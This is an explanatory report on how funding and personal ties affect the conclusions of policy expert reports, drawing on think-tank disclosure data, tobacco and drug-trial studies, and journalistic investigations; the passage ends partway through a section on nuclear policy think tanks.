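# How sponsors and personal networks influence the conclusions of policy expert reports

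## What is an expert report, and what would count as influence on it?

An expert report is a document in which people presented as experts assess evidence for policymakers and draw conclusions or recommendations. Ministers, legislators and journalists rely on such reports because they rarely have the time or training to assess the research themselves. The experts have funders, old colleagues, and current and possible future employers, some of whom have a stake in the conclusions. That stake can be unusually direct in technology. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies control the data on how their products affect people and are also a major source of money for the researchers who study them.

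### Who writes the reports, and who pays

Many expert reports come from think tanks, organisations outside government that produce research and advice meant to affect policy. Universities produce far more research, but, as the transparency campaign Who Funds You? notes, academics may not be trying to change policy. In practice, the distinction is loose. On Think Tanks, a group that studies the sector, uses a wider definition for its directory. *State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) classified 67% of the directory's entries as non-profits, 16% as university institutes, 8% as governmental bodies and 5% as for-profit firms. Of them, 60% run on less than half a million dollars a year, so one grant can be a large part of the budget.

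Sponsors provide support in several forms. A core grant covers salaries, rent and administration, regardless of what the staff choose to study. A project grant pays for one piece of research on a topic that the sponsor and think tank have agreed on. Under a contract, a client buys a specified product, much as it would from a consultancy. Gifts in kind are non-cash contributions, such as data, computing power or access to people. A company or ministry can also lend staff, continuing to pay an employee who works temporarily at the organisation writing the report.

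Preliminary figures in On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026) show that 18% of think tanks have primarily core funding, while more than half rely mostly or entirely on project grants. According to On Think Tanks' *How four think tanks are adapting as core funding declines* (2026), 70% of organisations work on project grants of two years or less. The Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, argues that core funding gives think tanks more intellectual independence. That is plausible, since an author who needs a new grant every other year has more reason to think about what the next funder wants. In the 2025 survey, 24% of think tanks said that they had responded to changes in funding by refocusing on funders' priorities, which changes the topics they study but not necessarily their findings.

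An organisation can also become dependent on a large core funder. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has received £8.1 million in core funding since 2006 from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the only funder with a role in its governance. Another 36 funders, including technology companies, give it grants, donations and in-kind support. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, says its income comes from membership subscriptions, publication sales, research contracts, donations and sponsored events, and that it receives no core funding from government.

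Members of official advisory panels, by contrast, are appointed by a government and usually keep their ordinary jobs, so most of their income comes from a university, hospital or company and very little from the panel. American law bars members of federal advisory committees from matters that could affect their own finances, their family's, or those of an organisation they serve. Officials can waive the rule when they judge that they need a member badly enough, and *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2010) reports that they have done so many times.

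Company research teams have the simplest arrangement, because the sponsor is also the employer. Scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

### Conflicts, ties and patterns

An author has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest could affect their professional judgement, whether or not it does. A garage mechanic who inspects a car's brakes and also sells new brakes has one, even if he is scrupulous and the brakes are worn through. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of guidance for American medicine, likewise treats finding a conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it.

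The National Academies' list of such interests includes money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. Institutions mostly regulate money because they can count it, but the chapter states that financial gain is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. This report therefore uses a separate term, network tie, for a personal or career link between people through a shared employer, teacher, co-author, board, funder or household. A restaurant critic who trained under a chef has a network tie to him, even if no money passes between them.

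Funding bias is a systematic tendency of sponsored work to favour the sponsor, compared with other work on the same question. For example, if hundreds of vacuum cleaner reviews on websites that earn commission from the maker were more favourable than reviews of the same machines elsewhere, that would be funding bias. A single glowing review would not show it. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied conflicts of interest at Tufts University, called the pattern the "funding effect". In *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, he says that it holds "on a population scale" but does not settle whether any single study is biased. His later article *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) describes the effect as a statistical correlation between outcomes and funding sources, and argues that this correlation needs examining before anyone attributes it to biased research, as people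 often do.

One rival explanation is a selection effect, in which the choice of whom to fund or appoint shifts the published conclusions without anyone changing their mind. If a homeowner asks three estate agents what the house is worth and hires the one with the highest figure, the asking price will be the highest of the three even though every agent gave an honest opinion. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the scientific version, "industrial selection", in which companies pick researchers whose views and methods already suit them and then do not interfere with their work.

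### Results, conclusions and recommendations

Influence can enter a report at different points, so it helps to distinguish its results, conclusions and recommendations. Suppose a town records 12 accidents at a junction in the year before it installs a speed camera and 8 in the year after. Those numbers are the result. "The camera prevented accidents" is a conclusion, which is contestable because accidents might have fallen anyway. "The town should buy forty more" is a recommendation, which also depends on the price and on how else the town could spend the money. A camera manufacturer could sway the conclusion or the recommendation without changing the accident counts.

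Sponsors of nutrition research seem to commonly influence how the question is framed or how the results are interpreted. Food Politics' *Industry-funded research #4* reports that scholars of funding effects find the influence there, and seldom find fault with how sponsored studies are carried out.

Studies of Facebook show how much a conclusion can depend on interpretation. Researchers from Meta, its parent company, worked with outsiders on the 2020 American election and measured a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015, well under the customary limit of 0.05. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta had used a looser limit of 0.1 in research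 on the platform's benefits to well-being, and that by this standard the same result would have counted as an effect on voting. The correction is respectable practice, and the researchers need not have chosen it to get a particular answer. But a reader who saw only the word "insignificant" would not know how close the decision was.

### Three claims that people confuse

People who argue about sponsored reports tend to conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a tie exists, that the tie changed the conclusion, and that the conclusion is false.

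A tie to a sponsor, such as a grant, a salary, a shareholding or a past job, is a matter of record, though the record may be hard to find. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15% to 20% of the papers by purely academic authors acknowledged a company, but only three papers in the whole collection included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Think tanks also vary in what they disclose about their donors.

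To show that the tie changed the conclusion, one has to say what would have appeared without it, and a list of donors cannot supply that. The sponsor may have looked for people who already agreed, in which case the money changed who got published but not what any author thought. Or the money may have changed nothing. In the 2025 think tank survey, for example, Ulloa and colleagues thank the Hewlett Foundation for long-term funding. Hewlett promotes core grants, as noted above, but they concluded that core funding is "not a panacea", having found no significant difference in staff size, contract length or turnover between think tanks that had it and those on project money. This does not prove that Hewlett had no influence on the survey, but predicting the conclusion from the donor's preference would have given the wrong answer.

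Experts disagree about whether donors influence think tanks' work. In 2014 the *New York Times* published an investigation into foreign governments' donations to think tanks in Washington. James McGann, who ran a well-known ranking of think tanks at the University of Pennsylvania, called it a "witch hunt" with "not a shred of evidence" that the money had compromised anyone. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz thought the investigation's conclusions were "pretty much beyond dispute", and added that think tanks have personal and political dependencies as well as financial ones. Ilya Lozovsky quotes both men in *Think Tanks*, an article reprinted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). McGann is right that a charge of influence requires evidence, but a lack of proof is a weak defence when outsiders cannot see the drafts and emails or know which projects were never proposed.

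Even proof that a conclusion was influenced would not show that it is false. A mechanic may recommend new brakes only because he wants the sale, and the old brakes may still be worn through. Krimsky imagines a judge who sends a convict to a private prison in which the judge owns shares; a colleague with no shares might have given exactly the same sentence. Experts with no sponsor also get things wrong.

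Researchers accused of a conflict often say that readers should ignore ties and judge the work. That is good advice for a reader who can check the data, but the National Academies reply that most people who depend on expert judgement cannot check it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Policy reports also involve many close calls, with decent arguments on each side. The National Academies note that such calls are common in professional decisions, and that in those cases it matters a good deal whether one can trust the person deciding.

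### How a report can mislead when every sentence is true

Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the science was sound and even important, but it also drew attention away from cigarettes. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on sedentary habits and obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction". Checking each sentence against the evidence would reveal no problem, because the sponsors influenced which questions were studied.

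The choice of what to measure can have the same effect. When Twitter, now X, studied whether user-written notes could slow misinformation, its researchers measured how much engagement with a post fell after a note was attached, and found a substantial drop. But most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion about how well the scheme worked.

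A sponsor can also influence the evidence by leaving some results unpublished. Meta has published findings that Facebook helps the bereaved, encourages reciprocity and brings voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that each may well be true, but together they give a lopsided account if the company withholds less welcome findings. Outsiders can rarely establish whether it does. The same critics know of no published Facebook study of a measure against hate speech that failed. They suspect that some unpublished ones exist, but they infer this only from the lack of published examples. The documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked are firmer evidence, because they contained internal research on harm to teenagers' mental health from Instagram, which Meta also owns. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a study of how propagandists can sway a scientific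 community, singles out selective sharing of results and industrial selection as the subtler dangers, neither of which requires anyone to write a falsehood.

### Relative risk, odds ratio and confidence interval

Researchers usually look for funding bias by sorting studies by sponsor and counting the favourable conclusions. Suppose 60 of 100 reports by authors with soft-drink industry funding oppose a sugar tax, compared with 40 of 100 reports by authors without it.

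The relative risk is the ratio of the two proportions, 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. ("Risk" is a medical term that here means only the share of reports with a given conclusion.) Sponsored reports are therefore one and a half times as likely to oppose the tax. The odds ratio is the ratio of the two groups' odds, where odds are the number of reports that oppose the tax divided by the number that do not. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, for the sponsored reports and 40/60, or about 0.67, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

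The two measures nearly agree when the conclusion is rare and drift apart as it becomes common:

| Opposed, of 100 sponsored reports | Opposed, of 100 other reports | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.53 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Someone who reads the odds ratio in the bottom row as "six times as likely" overstates the relative risk fourfold.

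Both figures come from a sample, and another 200 reports would give somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The interval for the relative risk of 1.5 runs from about 1.12 to 2.00, which excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference. With only 20 reports in each group and the same proportions (12 and 8), the interval would run from about 0.79 to 2.86, so the data would be compatible with both no difference and a nearly threefold one.

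For a trend or a difference, a value of 0 rather than 1 means no change or no difference. Hagendorff and Meding estimated that the share of conference papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, with an interval from 2.7 to 4.4. For papers by company authors alone, they estimated a rise of 0.1 percentage points a year, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.4. This interval includes 0, so there is no detectable trend.

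The confidence interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. If soft-drink companies commission reports on different questions than other sponsors do, or leave the reports they dislike unpublished, a researcher can count thousands of published reports and get a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

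## Do sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor?

In medicine, sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. Researchers have measured funding bias more thoroughly in medicine than in most fields, because many sponsored and unsponsored studies address the same questions and because it is usually clear which answer a drug company would prefer. The size of the gap and its causes are harder to establish.

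### Reviews of passive smoking

Scientists who reviewed the research on passive smoking in the 1980s and early 1990s disagreed about whether it damages health, although they had much the same studies to draw on. Barnes and Bero (1998) tried to explain the disagreement in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers and found 106 English-language reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Review articles resemble policy reports in that their authors usually draw conclusions from other people's studies instead of collecting new data.

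Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero wanted to test. The assessors and either Barnes or Bero also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted reviewers as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) examined 106 reviews of passive smoking. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Of the other 75 reviews, 10 (13%) reached the same conclusion.

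Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly affiliation predicted a review's conclusion, holding constant the review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year of publication. The odds ratio for affiliation was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, and none of the other factors predicted the conclusion. The BMJ news item reported this as "88 times more likely", but that misreads the odds ratio as a relative risk, which is about 7 (94% divided by 13%). The interval is very wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm. If one more had done so, the odds ratio calculated from the raw counts would have fallen from about 94 to about 61.

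The quality of a review did not predict its conclusion. A reviewer can summarise every study accurately and still decide that the ones showing harm are too weak to count. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero writes that researchers have found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods. She points instead to how sponsors frame the question, how researchers conduct the study and whether it is published.

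Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, and these help explain the pattern. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the industry's trade association to develop and publicise medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Notes from a London meeting in 1988 describe a Philip Morris plan for teams of scientists in key countries to review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". Law firms that represented tobacco companies also chose and paid for literature reviews on other aspects of smoking.

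The documents are good evidence that companies wanted a particular conclusion in print, though the pattern could still be a selection effect. An official reading the literature at the time would have seen much the same thing either way. Of all the articles, 37% found no harm, compared with 13% when the affiliated reviews are excluded.

Bero's chapter also had sponsors, including the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme for research on tobacco-related disease. Neither is neutral about cigarettes, so it helps that the assessors in the 1998 study did not know whose reviews they were scoring. A more serious limitation is that tobacco manufacturers had an unusually strong reason to fight the evidence, and few other sponsors have run a campaign like theirs. A sevenfold difference is therefore a poor estimate of the usual effect of sponsorship.

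### Trials of drugs and devices

Trials of medical products provide a more typical figure. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. They pooled the results of 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with other studies.

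Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (interval 1.19 to 1.51).

The two ratios are close, so most of the gap was already present in the results. Interpretation may have added to it. In the six papers with data on this, the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their results, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

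Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on safety, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. The relative risk was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have reported them anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as the others.

Such counts show how often a product looked good but not how large the measured benefit was. According to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, nineteen of the papers compared the size of that benefit, but the reviewers could not pool the results because the papers reported their data differently.

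Company-sponsored trials do at least as well as independent ones on the standard "risk of bias" checks that medical reviewers use. These checks cover whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee who would get which treatment, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, how many patients dropped out, and whether researchers reported all the outcomes they had planned to measure. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version of the review, found that sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on four of these checks. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets the drug, with a relative risk of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) for passing the check.

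Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias the standard checks cannot explain. Bero, one of the reviewers, said in a 2017 article on Medical Xpress, a science news site, that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

Sponsored trials may also favour the sponsor's drug because the drug is good. A company that has spent years on a drug will usually pay for large trials only if the drug seems to work. In that case the trials would be sound, and the checks would find no problems. The pooled counts cannot rule this out, so they alone don't support the reviewers' statement that sponsorship "leads to" better results.

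### Guidelines, committees and editorials

Policy reports mostly interpret evidence that other people have collected, so their closest medical equivalents are documents that advise doctors and regulators on how to interpret trials, rather than the trials themselves. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of four types of these documents. Clinical guidelines recommend how to diagnose and treat patients. Advisory committee reports record outside experts' advice to a body such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. Opinion pieces include editorials, commentaries and letters. Narrative reviews summarise research without a systematic search for it.

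For each type, the team compared how often documents favoured the drug or device when their authors or committee members had financial conflicts of interest and when they had none. They also calculated a "number needed to read", which is how many conflicted documents someone would have to read, in place of unconflicted ones, to find one additional favourable recommendation.

| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk (95% interval) | Number needed to read |
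|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) | 8.3 |

All four intervals include 1. Combining the four types gives a relative risk of 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44 that excludes 1, but the team had not planned that analysis. They also examined 17,816 individual votes by advisory committee members. Members with a financial conflict were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21). That interval is narrow, but members of a committee hear the same presentations and one another's arguments, so their votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgements would.

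People have drawn different conclusions from these figures. In the Cochrane version, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), Nejstgaard and her co-authors suggest that patients and doctors mainly use guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews by authors without financial conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a guide for readers, cites the estimate for guidelines, points to its interval and says it remains uncertain how much conflicts influence recommendations. That caution is fair for guidelines alone, but the estimates for all four types point the same way and three of them are nearly equal, which makes chance a poor explanation.

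Confounding is harder to dismiss. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents being compared could have differed in more than their authors' conflicts of interest. Some documents covered different cancer drugs, for example, or the same diabetes drug in children and in adults. Companies tend to consult specialists who work on promising treatments, and those specialists may recommend the treatments because the treatments are promising. The team rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

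Two of the studies avoided part of this problem by each comparing a single pair of guidelines, one written by authors with conflicts of interest and one by authors without. One pair concerned efalizumab, a drug for psoriasis. In both pairs, only the guideline whose authors had conflicts was favourable, though two pairs are limited evidence. Another hint comes from the FDA, which tightened its rules on committee members' conflicts in 2008. A study confined to meetings from that year onwards found a weaker association than the three other studies in the pool.

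There is also reason to think the estimates are too low. Eleven of the 21 studies relied entirely on what authors had disclosed. If some authors in the "unconflicted" group had undisclosed ties that affected their conclusions, the measured difference between the two groups would be too small.

Opinion pieces have by far the largest estimate, although results varied widely across the studies behind it. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that editorialists have more room for interpretation, whereas narrative reviews go through peer review and guideline panels increasingly follow standard methods. This is plausible, but strict methods evidently do not guarantee a small gap. The team also cites an earlier review of systematic reviews, which follow stricter methods than any of the four types in the table. Those with industry funding or conflicted authors were 1.98 times as likely to reach favourable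 conclusions (1.26 to 3.11).

The team found only one usable study of interests other than money. It covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, and those with a radiologist among the authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Even here the interest is partly financial, because radiologists earn part of their income from screening.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

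Bero co-wrote all three research papers described so far, and Andreas Lundh co-wrote two of them. This network tie could lead a sceptic to ask whether a small circle of researchers keeps finding what it expects. Bero did not help select studies for the 2020 review, because she had co-written one of the candidates. It still helps that an economist at Ohio State University has studied the question with a different method, designed to address the objection that companies simply fund better drugs.

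Different sponsors often test the same pair of drugs against each other, and *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares their results. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then paid for trials against Prozac, made by its competitor Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. In every trial, neither patients nor doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

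She collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial or had a tie to an author. The calculation for paroxetine, another antidepressant, illustrates the method. When the drug was sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo figure matters because patients differ from trial to trial, and in some trials more of them improve whatever they take.

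Oostrom made the same kind of comparison across all the drug pairs at once, allowing for the year of publication and the rating scale used. On average, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. (A standard deviation measures how widely a set of figures is spread.) A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come out as the best treatment in its trial.

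The objection was partly right. Companies funded drugs that were more effective than those funded by governments and universities, and they chose weaker competitors to test them against. Both habits make a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials misleading. But they don't fully explain the gap, which remained after Oostrom controlled for both.

Timing could also have biased her estimate. A company tends to test its drug early, and a drug that reaches the market partly through lucky early results will do worse in later trials, whoever pays for them. When she allowed for the time since approval, the effect fell only slightly, to about 0.14. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave large trials more weight than small ones. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the evidence for the effect comes mainly from antidepressants.

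Most of the effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. A result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely for sponsored drugs and 3 points more likely for unsponsored drugs, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. When Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials for which she had data, the sponsorship effect shrank by 20%.

The results of many other trials never become public. Of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers registered publicly between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in her data, which suggests that about four trials were conducted for every one she could see. If each known unpublished trial is counted as four, the effect shrinks by about 50%. If there were four trials for every one in the data, published or not, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it shrinks by about 90%.

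Oostrom describes this as a back-of-the-envelope exercise. The estimates range from 20% to 90% because they use different assumptions about trials that no one can inspect, and the 90% figure requires the strongest assumption. Still, the gap narrowed after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require advance registration of trials, which fits the explanation.

She found no sign that sponsors gained an advantage through the measurable features of a trial, such as its length, the dose, or the age and illness of the patients. Her best estimate is that these features account for 4% of the effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so their contribution could be substantial. She also could not measure some features that matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

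If sponsored trials favour the sponsor mainly because unfavourable ones go unpublished, the published trials can be honest and well run, and the standard checks will find little wrong with them. A reader of twelve favourable trials cannot tell from their methods sections that others went unpublished.

### What carries over to policy reports

In any sponsored research, competent methods are weak evidence that the sponsor had no influence, and the work a sponsor chooses not to publish can matter more than anything in the published text. Unpublished work is a greater problem for policy reports than for drug trials. Oostrom could estimate the number of missing trials because medicine has a public registry. Policy research generally has no equivalent, so outsiders cannot count the reports that a ministry or company commissioned but did not publish.

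The numbers from drug trials apply less well to policy reports. An antidepressant trial has a measured outcome, usually the share of patients whose score on a depression scale falls by at least half, so sponsored and independent trials can be compared on the same measure. A report on a sugar tax may have to weigh children's teeth against poor families' grocery bills, and two honest authors can weigh them differently. Oostrom points out that psychiatric scales are subjective and leave more leeway than laboratory tests. Policy judgements leave even more, so sponsors' influence could be larger in policy reports than in trials, but it would be harder to detect.

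Passive smoking is unusual because the scientific answer became clear. The reviews that found no harm were wrong, and readers can now check who wrote them. Many policy questions are never settled this way. If a government rejects a sugar tax, for example, nobody will observe what the tax would have done.

It can also be hard to tell what the sponsor wanted. Wyeth wanted Effexor to outperform Prozac, but a foundation that funds work on housing may have several aims, or may only want to know what works. Researchers who study think tanks and university energy centres have to decide which conclusions suit the donor before they can count them.

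Finally, policy research has few authors without a sponsor to serve as a neutral comparison, so a report funded by one interested party must often be compared with a report funded by its opponent. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.16 standard deviations when she compared company trials with those run by governments and academics. The effect was 0.25 when she compared companies only with one another, because the sponsors had opposing interests. Similarly, someone who compares an oil company's report with an environmental group's and attributes the whole difference to the oil money will probably overstate how much that money influenced the conclusion.

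## What has been found about think tanks and their donors?

American law does not require think tanks to disclose their donors, which can make it hard to compare a think tank's conclusions with its donors' interests. For *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Quincy Institute searched the annual reports and donor lists of 50 prominent American think tanks. Eighteen (36%) revealed nothing about their funders, 23 gave partial information, and nine met the institute's standard for full transparency.

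### Who discloses their donors

Partial disclosure can leave out a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations lists its corporate members in three bands, the highest labelled $100,000, so a gift of $10 million would look the same as one of $100,000. Brookings listed nine anonymous sources that together gave just under $4 million in 2023. Its policy sometimes lets foundations and individuals stay anonymous, but not companies or governments.

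Outsiders cannot check a think tank's claim of independence if it does not publish its donors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Quincy researchers that it had stopped taking money from the defence industry to protect its independence, but it does not publish its corporate donors. The American Enterprise Institute publishes no donors at all, although a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. Between 2021 and 2024, 34% of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organisations that disclose no donors.

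The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank with donors, and it opposes what it calls an overly militarised American foreign policy. Its database covers only money from foreign governments, the American government and military contractors. A think tank with other views might have tracked foundations or trade unions instead. The institute gave itself four stars out of five for transparency, with the fifth star going only to organisations that publish exact amounts. Its choice of donors to track does not affect the count of 18, which anyone can check on the think tanks' own websites.

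Disclosure seems to be more common outside North America. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025), by a co-author of the Quincy study, reports an international survey in which 35% of the North American think tanks that responded disclose their funding sources, compared with 58% in Africa and 67% in Asia. Quincy's own count was higher, with 32 of 50 think tanks (64%) publishing at least some donors. This may be because Quincy picked prominent organisations, while the survey covers whichever ones replied. Think tanks willing to answer questions about their funding may also be more open than the rest, in which case the true rates are lower in every region.

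The think tanks in the Quincy Institute's database that publish their donors reported at least $110 million from foreign governments between 2019 and 2023, and at least $34.7 million from large military contractors. The institute states that none of its data implies causation. Showing causation would require evidence of the dealings between donors and authors.

### Agreements, memos and leaked emails

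Journalists have made some of that evidence public. The 2014 *New York Times* investigation, which McGann called a witch hunt, drew on interviews and documents, including a 2012 report on Norway's role in American foreign policy research. In a passage that the Quincy Institute also quotes, the report's author described funding think tanks as a way to gain access in Washington, and reported that some think tanks were "openly conveying" that they could serve only the foreign governments that paid.

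The *Times* also described an agreement under which Norway funded the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, to press American officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme. The agreement is good evidence of what Norway wanted, but weaker evidence that the money changed anyone's mind at the think tank, because a centre devoted to global development might well have favoured more aid anyway.

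A visiting fellow at Brookings' centre in Qatar said in the *Times* that he had been told during his job interview not to criticise the Qatari government in his papers. He said readers of such work might not be getting a false story, but "they are not getting the full story". Brookings maintained that its scholars were independent. If the fellow was right, readers could not have detected the restriction from the papers, because it affected only what he left out.

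In 2016 the *Times* turned its reporting to corporate donors. One example was Lennar, a home builder that gave money to Brookings and wanted support for a large redevelopment in San Francisco. Brookings denied that it had compromised its integrity. The two accounts can be at least partly reconciled, because a company can profit from a respected institution's attention to its project even if every scholar there sincerely thinks the project is good.

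In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, received $250,000 for a private study of whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) should join an international agreement on missile technology. The agreement had hindered the country's attempts to buy armed drones. *The Intercept*, a news site, obtained a leaked email in which the think tank's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later praised the finished study for pushing the debate "in the right direction". The client clearly influenced the question, as clients usually do, but the emails do not show what the researchers would have concluded for a different client. The Quincy Institute adds that in August 2020 the United States announced plans to sell the UAE armed drones, but that was four years later and could have happened for many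 other reasons.

In another case, the Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument, so the donor apparently failed to change the conclusion despite this direct opportunity.

The Center for American Progress, which had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the UAE, drafted a statement condemning the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia, an ally of the UAE. After an email exchange with its national security experts, the organisation dropped the call for consequences and asked the American government only to take further steps to "reassess" the relationship. This may have been self-censorship, which means leaving out a topic, finding or wording because a sponsor or colleague might object. It may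 also have been an ordinary disagreement about foreign policy. The answer depends on whether the experts had the donor in mind.

The best-known dispute of this kind took place at New America, another Washington think tank, where Barry Lynn ran a programme that studied the power of large companies. Google was a donor, and Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of its parent company, had chaired New America's board. In June 2017 Lynn published a statement welcoming the European Commission's fine against Google for abusing its position in online search, and within months his entire team had left.

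Lynn said New America had expelled his team because of pressure from Google. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said the content of Lynn's work had nothing to do with the decision and that he had repeatedly failed to be open and collegial with the rest of the institution. Google denied any part in the decision. Both sides agree on the sequence of events but dispute the motive, which is hard to prove. New America had housed a critic of monopolies for years while accepting Google's money, which counts somewhat in its favour.

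Even on Lynn's account, nobody on his team changed their views. They set up their own organisation and continued to criticise Google. The selection of views that New America published would have changed, so someone who read only its later reports would have seen less criticism of a donor.

### What nuclear policy analysts say in private

Leaks come from whichever institutions happen to be hacked, sued or investigated. Researchers can choose their cases more systematically by interviewing people, as Egeland and Pelopidas did in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), a study of funding and nuclear weapons policy. They took the top 40 think tanks in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence from a well-known 2017 ranking, which gave 53 organisations because many appeared on both lists. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one that worked only on corruption,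 which left 45.

Egeland and Pelopidas then looked for donors with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons, namely companies that help make or maintain the weapons and governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. Of the 45 think tanks, 58% had taken money from such companies, 91% from such governments and 56% from both. The two researchers say every think tank in the sample had at least one such donor. Their percentages imply that about 42 did, though the others may have had formal links to a government instead.

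That result is less striking than it sounds, because few large foreign policy institutes could avoid every donor on the list of interested governments. The list has 39 members, including all the countries then in NATO as well as Japan, Australia and South Korea, and even a small grant from the Danish foreign ministry would count. The finding therefore cannot distinguish dependent think tanks from independent ones. The sums also varied widely, from a very small share of a think tank's budget to almost all of it. The study did not count money from donors who favour disarmament, though its authors believe those sums are very small by comparison.

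The interviews are more informative. In 2020 and 2021 Egeland and Pelopidas spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers. (The Quincy Institute mistakenly says "dozens".) Several analysts described direct censorship but considered it rare. A senior researcher said a director had cancelled their project under pressure from its main funder. Another recalled that their think tank went bankrupt after a government abruptly withdrew its grants, in their view because staff had questioned nuclear deterrence. In a third case, a funder had people disinvited from an event.

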